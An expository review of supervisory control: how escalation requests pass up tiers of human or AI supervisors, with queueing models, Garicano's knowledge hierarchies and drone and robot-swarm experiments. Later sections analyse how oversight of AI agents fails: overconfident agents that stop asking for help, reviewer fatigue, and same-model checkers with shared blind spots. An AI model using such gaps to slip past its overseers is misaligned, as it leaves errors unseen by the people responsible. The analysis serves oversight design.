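Where signals travel slowly or links are rare, the limits on contact affect how much autonomy a machine is given, rather than the other way round. An operator who works a remote arm through a delay tends to make a small movement, then stop and wait to see the result. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a way to avoid this, since a computer at the remote site can correct the arm's movements without waiting for the operator.

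Suppose a job takes 20 movements of five seconds each, and the operator waits after each one for a signal to go out and return. Without delay, the job takes 100 seconds. If the operator is on Earth and the machine is on the Moon, the round trip is about 2.6 seconds and the job takes 152 seconds. Between Earth and Mars, the round trip varies from about 6 to 44 minutes, and at 20 minutes the job takes nearly seven hours. If the machine can perform all 20 movements from one command, the operator waits only once.

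A poor link can have a similar effect on people at much shorter distances. In a pilot study with 20 operators, *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) reports that people waited significantly longer between interactions with their robots as the link lost more information. Their workload rose, their performance fell, and two operators chose to stop when the loss reached 2 and 2.5 seconds. The longer gaps did not indicate greater autonomy, since the robots were no more capable of working alone.

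For a machine that a person can reach only at set times, the gap between contacts determines how much neglect time it needs. Suppose a rover's controllers can send it instructions once a day, and it can work for two hours before it meets something it cannot handle. It will then stand idle for up to 22 hours. Basich and colleagues describe a rover that stops when a wheel meets unexpected resistance and waits for a new plan from its command centre. The controllers can't intervene more often, so the rover will get more done only if it can handle more by itself. Cummings and Mitchell mention that waiting can be extremely hazardous for some machines, such as underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate.

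Scarce contact also caps the intervention rate. A Mars rover with one contact a day can receive at most one round of instructions a day, even if it needs help ten times an hour. A warehouse robot whose supervisor answers within a minute might log fifty interventions a day, and most of the difference could be due to the rover's limited contact with Earth.

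## Models of how requests for help pass up a chain of supervisors

A fleet too large for one supervisor needs several, and those supervisors need someone to handle the problems they can't resolve. Each level of this chain is called a tier and may consist of people or machines. How often people near the top must step in depends on how many problems the tiers below pass up. That number can stay the same or rise even as the machines at the bottom become more autonomous.

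### Nested control loops

The controllers within a single machine can form a small chain of command, in which some set targets for others. Smith's *Digital Control of Industrial Processes* describes a chemical reactor inside a jacket of water. An outer control loop compares the reactor's temperature with its target and calculates how warm the jacket should be. An inner loop then adjusts the flow of water until the jacket reaches that temperature.

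*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* divides the control of a drone into three such loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop, navigation, follows a route, arrives on time and avoids no-fly zones. The outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, since a falling aircraft cannot follow a route. A failure in an outer loop can be much milder. Smith notes that when a computer that sets targets for a plant's controllers breaks down, the targets stay at their last values, so the inner loops can keep running.

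Inner loops also run much faster. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) proposed a layered architecture in which control slows about tenfold at each higher level, while plans reach about ten times further ahead. *RCS* (Albus and Barbera) gives typical figures for an autonomous army vehicle. The last column below is a simple calculation that assumes one new plan per planning horizon, though a real system may plan more often.

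| Level | How far ahead it plans | New plans per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Servo (single actuators) | 0.05 seconds | 72,000 |
| Primitive (steering, speed) | 0.5 seconds | 7,200 |
| Subsystem (obstacle-free paths) | 5 seconds | 720 |
| Vehicle | 50 seconds | 72 |
| Section | 10 minutes | 6 |
| Platoon | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| Battalion | 24 hours | 0.04 |

The top three levels stand in for the vehicle's military commanders. The vehicle carries these levels on board so that, when it has lost contact with its commanders, it can estimate what they would order.

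An operator may connect to this system at any level, and the level largely determines how often the operator has to act. For machine tools, Albus's *The NIST Real-Time Control System (RCS)* lists operator commands that range from overriding the feed rate to an emergency stop. Suppose a supervisor gives each of ten vehicles a new plan every ten minutes, or 60 plans an hour. If one vehicle loses the level that finds obstacle-free paths, the supervisor has to steer it, which takes a decision every five seconds. During a 20-minute repair, 18 plans for the other nine vehicles also fall due.

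When an inner loop fails, the supervisor has to turn attention to it and away from the outer loops. Cummings and colleagues write that flying a drone by hand leaves little mental capacity for anything else, and they link numerous crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, to operators who prioritized the loops wrongly. In all nine studies they reviewed, researchers had automated the innermost loop. Operators who had to navigate or manage the mission without automated help could handle only one or two vehicles. With some automated help with both tasks, they could handle four or five. The number reached 8 to 12 in three studies with the most automated navigation.

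Those figures come from simulation studies done for other purposes, and Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards. The two drone studies with the highest numbers also involved weapons on one-way flights, which leave little time to intervene. The comparison is better evidence for the order in which to automate the loops than for any particular number of vehicles.

### Span times escalation

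The higher levels of a layered controller avoid overload by making decisions less often. A chain of supervisors needs something similar, because each supervisor collects requests from several subordinates. Suppose that each worker at the bottom, human or machine, makes r requests an hour. Each supervisor has a span of s subordinates and passes on a fraction p of the requests that arrive. A first-tier supervisor receives s × r requests an hour. A second-tier supervisor has s subordinates who each pass up a fraction p of that load, so the load is multiplied by s × p. The same multiplication applies at every further tier:

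requests per hour for a supervisor in tier k = r × s × (s × p)^(k − 1)

With a span of ten and six requests an hour from each worker, the loads are as follows.

| Fraction passed up | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 120 | 240 |

If the third tier is a single person, this chain has 10 supervisors in the second tier, 100 in the first and 1,000 workers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) counts posts the same way, by multiplying the spans above them, and allows either a person or an AI to fill each post. In every row of the table, the workers make 6,000 requests an hour and the first tier has the same workload, but the person at the top gets 16 times as many requests in the last row as in the first.

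The load on each supervisor stays level from tier to tier when s × p, the span multiplied by the share of requests passed up, is exactly 1. Above that it grows at every tier, so a chain with a span of ten cannot keep passing up more than a tenth of its requests without eventually overloading the upper tiers. If supervisors in the two lower tiers become slightly more cautious and pass up 20 per cent of requests instead of 10, the load at the top quadruples.

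A smaller span relieves the upper tiers more than the lower ones. If each request takes a minute, 60 an hour leave a supervisor no free time, and the 70 per cent limit on workload would allow only 42. Cutting the span from ten to seven, with p at 0.1, gives each supervisor 42 requests an hour in the first tier, 29 in the second and 21 in the third. However, three tiers then cover 343 workers instead of 1,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which applies the idea of span to people and AI agents that oversee other agents, notes that the best span depends on the goal, the field of work and the importance of cost relative to reliability. A span that suits customer service may be unsafe in a hospital.

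Supervisors also have problems of their own. An AI supervisor might need a bigger budget, or a ruling when two of its subordinates want the same resource. If each supervisor adds g requests an hour to those it passes on, the rule becomes

load in the next tier = s × (p × load in this tier + g)

When g = 1, each supervisor adds one extra request an hour. With p at 0.05, the loads are then 60, 40 and 30 instead of 60, 30 and 15, so the load at the top doubles. Further tiers would bring the load down towards 20 but never below it. With p at 0.1, the load climbs from 60 to 70 to 80 instead of staying level.

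The fraction of requests that a tier passes upward can depend as much on the rules as on the tier's ability. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes tiers of AI agents that check one another's reasoning about healthcare safety. A case can move up because an agent has low confidence in its answer, because the risk is high or because the agents disagree. The agents often reported higher confidence when they requested a human clinician, so low confidence alone does not explain those requests. Rules of this kind set a minimum number of requests that reach the top. If 2 per cent of the 6,000 hourly requests in the example were of a type reserved for the top, the person there would get at least 120 an hour, however capable the lower tiers became.

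### When the workers improve

It seems natural that more capable workers would mean fewer interruptions for everyone above them. Whether they do depends on which requests disappear.

Suppose 100 workers, which might be AI agents, make 600 requests an hour to a first tier of ten supervisors, with one supervisor above them. The first tier settles 540 requests and passes up 60, so p, the fraction passed up, is 0.1. An upgrade then lets the workers settle the easier 300 requests themselves, all of which the first tier would have settled anyway. The first tier now receives 300 requests an hour and settles 240. Requests have halved but p has doubled to 0.2, so 60 an hour still reach the top supervisor.

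The fraction of requests that first-tier supervisors pass up has risen because the easy cases no longer reach them, although they handle the hard cases as before. A manager who looked only at that fraction might wrongly conclude that the supervisors had become less able or less willing to decide.

The effect of an upgrade depends on which requests the workers learn to settle. If they learned to settle half of the requests of every difficulty, p would stay at 0.1 and the top would receive 30 an hour. If they learned to settle only the hardest 60, the first tier would still handle 540, but the top would receive none. In practice, workers probably tend to learn to settle the easy requests first, as a single supervisor's machines often do, though the abilities of AI can be uneven in surprising ways.

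The employer's response matters as much. Each first-tier supervisor now handles 30 requests an hour instead of 60 and appears to have time to spare. If the employer doubles the number of workers to 200, the first tier returns to its old load, but the top supervisor's load rises from 60 to 120. Greater autonomy at the bottom has then led to more interventions at the top, because the employer used the first tier's free time without considering that the second tier had none.

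### Garicano's model of a knowledge hierarchy

Economists developed a similar model by asking why firms have layers. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, argues that layers are a natural solution when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists above them handle the rest. A worker tries each problem and passes it up if that fails, so nobody has to diagnose it in advance.

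Alfred Sloan, head of General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Economists call this arrangement, in which senior people see only the problems that others could not solve, management by exception. The term can also mean that a machine acts unless somebody vetoes it.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of the model with two layers, workers and "solvers". Each job comes with a problem of unknown difficulty, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge z solves any problem easier than z, and so solves a share z of all problems. Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers n that keeps one solver fully busy then satisfies

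h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose a worker spends one hour on each problem and a question takes six minutes of the solver's time, so h is 0.1. If workers solve 80 per cent of their problems and ask about the other 20 per cent, the solver can support 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 of them. Together they ask ten questions an hour, which takes up all of the solver's time. If the workers solve 90 per cent, the solver can support 100 of them and still answers ten questions an hour.

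The basic fan-out formula gives the same result for one supervisor of many machines, and neither it nor this model accounts for waiting.

Garicano's framework also explains the selection effect. If the chain had a third tier, a solver who could solve 95 per cent of all problems would pass the rest up to it.

| | Workers solve 80% | Workers solve 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per solver | 50 | 100 |
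| Questions to each solver per hour | 10 | 10 |
| Questions the solver cannot answer, per hour | 2.5 | 5 |
| Share of questions the solver passes up | 25% | 50% |

Five of every 100 jobs are too hard for the solver in both columns. The share of all jobs that gets past a tier depends on what that tier knows, not on what the workers know, as long as they know less than the solver. After the workers improved, a third-tier supervisor with ten solvers would therefore get 50 requests an hour instead of 25, purely because the solvers' teams had doubled in size. To bring that back down to 25, the firm would need solvers who could handle 97.5 per cent of all jobs.

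The model assumes that people's knowledge is nested, so that a solver knows everything a worker knows and more. It also assumes that firms can see exactly how much everybody knows. Both assumptions are strong, especially the second when applied to new AI systems, because users are often still finding out what those systems can do.

### AI as worker or as solver

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many as their computing power allows. In the main version of the model, an agent can do anything a person with that knowledge could do, so a firm can use agents as workers, with a person answering their questions, or as solvers that answer questions from people. Firms can also let agents work alone, in which case problems beyond the agents' knowledge go unsolved and generate no requests.

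AI's effect on people's work depends on how much it knows compared with the workforce it joins. An AI that knows about as much as an existing worker moves some people from routine work into answering questions as solvers. The most knowledgeable solvers then support AI workers. An AI that knows as much as an existing solver takes questions from the least knowledgeable workers and moves some former solvers into routine work. More capable AI can therefore reduce the number of people who answer requests for help and change who makes those requests.

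Spans also change. When the AI is at worker level, solvers who used to support people less knowledgeable than the AI get larger teams, because their new subordinates ask for help less often, while those who used to support people more knowledgeable than the AI get smaller ones. The paper applies the same rule in two illustrations, which are not forecasts. If each question takes half of a solver's time, the span is about 3.5 when the AI solves 42.5 per cent of problems and about 13 when it solves 85 per cent.

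The evidence that firms reorganise in this way is still anecdotal. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. This fits their prediction that the most knowledgeable people will switch to helping AI, so human workers will seek help from less knowledgeable colleagues.

The model also covers AI that technical limits or regulation restrict to giving advice. An AI's authority determines which way requests flow. An AI that may carry out work sends difficult cases to people, while one that may only advise receives them from people. In the model, total output is higher when AI may both carry out work and advise, but the least knowledgeable people gain more when it may only advise, because it then helps them without competing for their work.

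In this model, a firm never uses the same AI in both layers, because the AI solver could answer only the problems that the AI worker had already solved. The solver could not answer any question the worker passed up, so p in the chain model would be 1, and the upper tier of AI would only add delay.

*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that knowledge can be ranked on one scale. Each problem has two dimensions, and solving it requires enough knowledge of both. Suppose the difficulties on the two dimensions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person has knowledge of 0.9 on the first dimension and 0.5 on the second, and an AI has the reverse. Each can solve 45 per cent of problems alone. If one tries a problem and hands it to the other after failing, they solve 65 per cent. If they combine their knowledge on each problem, they solve 81 per cent. A second tier helps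 far more when it knows different things from the first, and passing a case up is only one way to use that difference.

### Requests that arrive together

The loads in these chains are averages. A supervisor who receives 48 requests an hour gets them at random intervals, not one every 75 seconds, and this causes waiting, as in the queue for a single supervisor. Waiting is worse higher in a chain because requests come from hundreds of workers, and the few workers already waiting for help hardly reduce the rate of new requests.

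*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models escalation as this kind of queue, with several operators sharing the requests. If a single operator takes a minute per request on average, the standard formula gives an average wait of 4 minutes at 48 requests an hour, 9 minutes at 54 and 19 minutes at 57. At 60 or more, the wait grows without limit.

SARC compares the time a request waits with the time during which an action can still be undone. Suppose an agent's action becomes irreversible after 8 minutes, and supervisors in both tiers receive 48 requests an hour. A request reaches a first-tier supervisor after 4 minutes on average, in time to prevent harm. If that supervisor spends a minute on it and passes it up, it waits another 4 minutes on average, so the second tier sees it after 9 minutes, too late to undo the action. The requests that most need a senior decision are therefore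 the most likely to be decided too late.

If no operator can respond in time, SARC requires the system to treat the action as denied. The alternatives are to hire more operators, narrow the conditions for asking, or block that type of action. Denial by default is safe only where doing nothing is safe, which is more likely to be the case for a bank transfer than for a car in a junction. Denial by default also complicates the records, because the log will contain a refusal that no person made.

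*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams that mix people and AI agents. Each time an agent finishes an item of work, there is some chance that it asks for help. Unanswered requests carry over to the next sprint, a fixed period of work. If 60 requests arrive per sprint and the team can answer 50, the backlog grows by ten each sprint. Requests also become more frequent as the team accumulates technical debt, which means shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. A team that postpones repairs can therefore receive more requests from the same agents.

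Requests with a common cause are more dangerous than random bunching, as when a power cut in San Francisco led many driverless taxis to ask for help at once. If all 1,000 workers in the earlier chain make a request at the same moment, each of the 100 first-tier supervisors receives ten, which take ten minutes to answer. If both tiers pass up the usual tenth, each second-tier supervisor also receives ten, as does the person at the top, and the surge is over in about half an hour. But a rare, widespread event is likely to be unfamiliar too. If both tiers therefore pass up 80 per cent of requests, 640 reach the top, and that person needs almost eleven hours to answer them.

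The speed of AI agents can make this worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a failure can spread through a group of agents before a person has time to intervene, and that escalation processes designed for a human pace receive more requests than they can handle. It recommends relying more on automatic limits on what agents can do, which work without anyone answering a request.

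Another remedy is to leave supervisors with spare capacity. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people direct simulated robots in search of bombs and mines, either alone or in pairs who shared the robots. People in pairs each controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than those working alone. In the harder version of the task, they also answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander, which suggests they had spare attention. Whetten and colleagues conclude that performance did not suffer, and they suggest, based on a separate simulation, that operators may do better below their maximum load.

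The experiment is weaker support than it sounds. Pairs found about 30 mines on average, against 28 for people working alone, so output per person nearly halved. Whetten and colleagues say this happened because the remaining mines became harder to find. They may be right, but in that case the experiment couldn't show how useful the spare attention was. It would help only when many requests came at once, and an employer who judged staffing by an ordinary hour would see it as waste.

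Reviewers also become less reliable as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models AI coding agents whose risky actions go to a person for approval, with each request using up some of that person's attention. In the model, safety is highest when the system escalates some actions and falls when it escalates them all. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous. If the system escalates the 100 that look riskiest, including 15 of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions they see stops 13 or 14. If it escalates all 1,000, an exhausted reviewer who catches 40 per cent stops eight. The paper scored real data but did not test human reviewers, so its finding that safety peaks at partial escalation is more credible than the exact position of that peak.

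### Errors that nobody reports

Every model so far starts with a worker that has detected that it needs help. A worker that fails to detect its own error sends no request up the chain.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied AI agents that could send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. They appeared to work at the second level of a scale whose third level requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The agents could not do this reliably. A third-level agent must see the limit coming and start the handover itself, so one that gets stuck and waits does not qualify.

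Suppose a group of agents attempts 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are beyond its ability. The agents recognise 60 of these and ask for help, and the other 40 go wrong unnoticed. A later version has the same ability but more confidence, so it asks for help only 30 times and gets 70 tasks wrong. Supervisors at every tier then receive fewer requests, just as they would if the agents had become more capable.

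Supervisors can find such errors only by checking work without being asked. In the first version, agents made no request on 940 tasks. A supervisor who checks a random 5 per cent of these looks at 47 tasks and, even with perfect judgment, finds on average only two of the 40 errors. That is nearly as many checks as there were requests, and they find even fewer errors as agents get better. Unlike the requests, the checks also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain in the other 893 tasks, though with so few errors in the sample, the estimate would be very uncertain.

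*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) distinguishes monitoring hierarchies from Garicano's, in which cases go up because they are rare or difficult. In a monitoring hierarchy, people at higher levels report on the work of those below, and the reports affect their pay. This relies on how well someone can judge a task, which depends on having done similar work nearby. The person best able to answer an agent's questions may therefore be poorly suited to checking its finished work, and a firm that designs its tiers around requests may have given little thought to who can check the work.

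### Shared blind spots

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If each of two checkers catches 80 per cent of faults and their mistakes are independent, the first misses 20 per cent and the second misses a fifth of those, so 4 per cent get through. But the second checker may find the same faults hard as the first did. If it catches only a fifth of what the first missed, 16 per cent get through.

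| Of 100 faults | Independent checkers | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first checker | 80 | 80 |
| Caught by the second | 16 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 16 |

Testing each checker alone would not reveal the difference, because the second checker in the right-hand column can still catch 80 per cent of all faults if it would also have caught 76 of the 80 that the first one caught. To measure the overlap, both checkers must examine the same faults, and somebody else must already know where those faults are.

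The records are also misleading. The second checker intervenes 16 times if it is independent of the first and four times if the two share a weakness, so the more dangerous arrangement has fewer interventions. A manager could easily take the lower number as a sign that the first checker had missed little. Adding a third checker with the same weakness, which catches a fifth of the remaining faults, would still let through almost 13 of the original 100 faults, while three independent checkers would let through fewer than one.

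Ide and Talamàs's model rules out using one AI in both layers, the extreme case in which the upper layer knows exactly what the lower layer knows and so adds no answers. Checking may be somewhat easier than solving, so a second copy of the same model could still catch careless slips, especially if it starts afresh and has different information. It is less likely to catch an error that comes from something the model learned wrongly, because both copies learned it.

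*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends borrowing the separation of duties from human organisations, so that no single actor can both start and approve an important action. A company could formally satisfy that rule by having one agent propose a payment and another approve it. But if both agents ran on the same model and shared a misunderstanding of the company's rules, neither would catch the mistake or ask anyone for help.

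## Experiments with one person supervising several vehicles

Simulator experiments can measure the quantities that models of supervision depend on, such as neglect time, interaction time and wait time. They suggest that neglect time depends partly on how busy the supervisor is, although the fan-out formula treats it as a property of the machine. They also suggest that much of a machine's wait time comes from problems its supervisor has not noticed.

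### Four aircraft and three kinds of delay

Cummings and Mitchell tested their wait-time formula with a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them military officers or officer cadets, each supervised four identical aircraft that flew planned routes by themselves. The supervisor changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, told each aircraft when to arm and fire. The versions differed in how the software helped with the schedule:

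- The manual version listed targets, deadlines and the next action due in a table.
- The passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline.
- The active version also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to avoid them.
- The super-active version made no suggestions, but armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is management by exception.

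Three people used each version. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

The software timed each delay from mouse clicks. Interaction time, measured from when an operator selected an aircraft with a problem to when they sent it a solution, averaged 82 seconds. A wait counted as queueing if the operator was busy with one aircraft and then moved straight to the next, and these waits averaged 35 seconds. A wait counted as unnoticed if an aircraft needed help while the operator was doing nothing, and these averaged 264 seconds. In a typical unnoticed wait, the operator had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let one fly into a danger zone.

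Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the total delay in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The waits from the busier session reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, with the smallest reduction under management by exception. The software had taken over routine firing, but operators still failed to notice aircraft that needed a new plan.

The experimenters assumed that inactive operators had not noticed a problem, so someone who was thinking about it without acting would have counted as unaware. That can hardly explain an average lapse of more than four minutes, though a few very long lapses may have raised the average. Three people per version are also too few to rank the versions reliably. And since everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, the experiment could not check the capacities calculated with the formula.

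Operators scored worst with the active version in the busier session, according to a companion paper by Cummings and Mitchell, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. This version warned of bottlenecks up to 15 minutes ahead, and many of the later ones were unlikely to happen. Operators fixated on them, repeatedly requesting later deadlines and putting off current problems. The aircraft were the same in every version, so in this case more help from the software led people to intervene more and do worse.

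Overloaded operators coped in different ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets.

### Neglect time depends on the supervisor

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the number of robots but kept the software the same. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick anything up, the person had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying an object on camera. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

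The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. People with six or eight robots lost more robots than people with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

The researchers grouped their measures by the part of the system each one describes. Interaction efficiency is how well a person helps one robot, neglect efficiency is how well a robot does when left alone, and attention allocation efficiency is how well the person chooses which robot to help. They estimated the last measure by using a simulation to work out which robot the person should have chosen each time, then counting how often the person chose it. People chose the right robot less often as robot teams grew.

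Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams. Neglect time rose sharply with team size, although the robots' software was identical. One reason is that people with large teams sent robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. The other is that people with few robots used their spare time to adjust routes that looked odd. Crandall and Cummings ended a neglect period when the robot reached its goal or the operator returned to it, whichever came first. Their neglect times therefore reflect how often people chose to step in as well as how often the robots needed them.

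Because of this, the capacity predicted by the basic fan-out formula rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session that supplied the data, and was in the right range only when that session had six or eight robots. Adding wait time made the predictions more consistent, but too low. A fourth method, which also took into account how well robots performed with and without attention, predicted a capacity of three robots in most cases and five in one.

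An invented example shows how this could mislead an employer. Suppose a person with two robots leaves each one alone for about 40 seconds between adjustments, and each adjustment takes 20 seconds. The formula gives a fan-out of three. If the same person had eight robots and left each alone for 100 seconds, the formula would give six. A pilot project with only a few robots per person is likely to overstate how often the robots need help, because people have time to adjust them more than necessary.

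### How many vehicles at each level of automation

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, compares experiments that automated different control loops. For each of nine cases, including work by Ruff and colleagues, it lists the largest number of vehicles one person controlled effectively. Software handled the innermost loop in every case, so the table gives the review's approximate ratings for the other two loops.

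| What the person supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, no further aids | Person | Person | 1 |
| Drones with an autopilot | By consent | Person | 2 |
| Drones with automatic alerts | Person | By consent | 2 |
| Drones (Ruff and colleagues) | By consent or exception | By consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that proposed plans | By consent | By consent | 4 |
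| Combat drones attacking air defences | By consent | Software offered options or acted by consent | 5 |
| Search munitions | Software | By consent or exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | By exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Software | By consent | 12 |

The person supervising twelve missiles still approved mission decisions, so management by consent doesn't by itself prevent one person from supervising a large fleet. Automating navigation may matter more, since navigation requires many small decisions, while a mission requires only a few large ones.

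The numbers in the last column are less comparable than they look. The first three rows come from a single experiment. Ruff and colleagues tested no more than four drones, so their participants may have been able to supervise more. In most of the experiments, expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable, without a common standard.

How many vehicles one person should supervise can depend on whether the standard is the best results or the most vehicles that person can manage. The review also describes a model of combat drones that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would fall significantly beyond about five drones, but that the best number was between two and four.

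### Consent, exception and the pace of work

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, people supervising up to four drones performed best, and understood the situation best, when the software acted only with their consent. This seems to conflict with the case for management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell add that a later study by the same group found no difference. In their own experiment, performance was worst with the active version, which they considered the closest to management by consent.

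The pace of the task may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose each approval takes 15 seconds. If four drones each propose an action every five minutes, the supervisor handles 48 proposals an hour, which takes 12 minutes. The approvals keep the supervisor informed and leave ample time for other work. If each drone proposes an action every minute, the 240 approvals take up the whole hour. Management by exception may then be preferable because the supervisor can let routine actions through and deal only with the doubtful ones.

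The results partly fit this explanation. With 7 unexpected events, the four versions in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell produced similar scores, and the active version fell behind only when there were 13. But the super-active version did no better than the manual or passive one in the busier session, so the experiment is stronger evidence against one scheduling aid than for management by exception. The active version was also an odd example of management by consent, because it suggested changes to the timetable but the operator still had to arm and fire each weapon by hand.

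Reliability may matter as much as pace. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reports that participants in experiments by Ruff and colleagues did worse, and trusted the software less, when it was less reliable. A veto system is more dangerous when many proposals are bad. But requiring consent also has a weakness. In the experiment with combat drones that proposed plans, operators got used to approving proposals that were usually right, and they hit more things that were not targets. An experiment would have to vary pace, reliability and the mode of supervision within the same task to separate these effects.

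### One commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA, a US military research agency, tested much larger groups with real vehicles in its OFFSET programme. At its final field exercise in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and small drones around an army urban training site. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commanders' workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

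The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and did not steer the vehicles. The team prepared a mission plan before each shift, and the commander sent signals to start its phases. The commander could also issue "tactics", such as surveying a building or returning to the launch area, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. In a press release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the job to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

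The commander sent commands in bursts. On the day official visitors watched, they started a plan with eight tactics at 10:00. At about 10:19, the commander issued 14 tactics in roughly a minute, which Adams and colleagues call a very high number. Shortly before 10:35, a single tactic was meant to send out almost sixty vehicles. That would be one intervention if counted by command, or almost sixty if counted by vehicle.

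The visitors also affected how often the commander intervened. Vehicles often blocked one another after a mass launch, and a commander would normally give them time to free themselves. With an audience watching, the commander intervened sooner to get the swarm moving. The vehicles were no less capable that morning, but they received help they might not have needed.

An algorithm estimated workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in that range, equivalent to about half an hour out of 17 hours. On the visitors' day, 16 per cent of estimates were in the overload range while the visitors watched, against 5 per cent afterwards. The longest continuous overload in any shift lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while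 the commander struggled with system faults and an unreliable radio network.

The estimates have serious weaknesses. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. Having too much to look at therefore could not raise the total, although one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the work. Stress probably raised the estimates by increasing heart and breathing rates. The threshold of 60 also cannot be compared with the 70 per cent limit on utilisation, because utilisation is a share of working time and the threshold is a score.

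The commanders' accounts are more informative about what made the job hard. Both said that choosing individual vehicles by hand added to their workload, and one felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic choice. Once, when only simulated drones were supposed to fly, the software might have launched real ones close to safety staff, so the commander had to go through the vehicles in the launch area one by one. Swarm size seems to have mattered less than whether the commander could direct the vehicles as a group.

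Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. Their evidence supports this for two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed on the commands, so an employer copying the arrangement would have to count them too.

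### Swarms that change size

The number of active vehicles at the exercise rose and fell within minutes as batteries ran down and simulated enemies disabled robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching. In two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

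People tended to report an equal or lower workload when the swarm had just grown by two or four drones than when its size had stayed the same, and an equal or higher one when it had just shrunk by that much. A person who has just watched 12 drones may therefore report a higher workload with 10 than someone who was already watching 10. This pattern disappeared when the size changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

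These effects were modest, and the participants only watched. If the effects hold for longer tasks, taking a few machines away from an overloaded supervisor may not help immediately. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

Developers continue to build systems for larger groups. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated teams of 200 aircraft, for which a human supervisor would set goals and limits and handle exceptions. The trials measured whether the aircraft reached their targets and survived. In one comparison, further training raised the success rate from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2 to 4 per cent. No person supervised the aircraft in these trials, so the results do not show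 how often a supervisor would have to intervene.

### Rare faults and shared causes

Experiments of this kind need frequent problems. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four aircraft for an hour, for a total of 48 aircraft-hours. If each aircraft had needed help once every 100 hours, the experiment would probably have passed without a single problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore scripted the events, and also ran the simulation about four times faster than real time. There were thirteen events in half an hour, or one every 2.3 minutes, which is about one every nine minutes at real speed.

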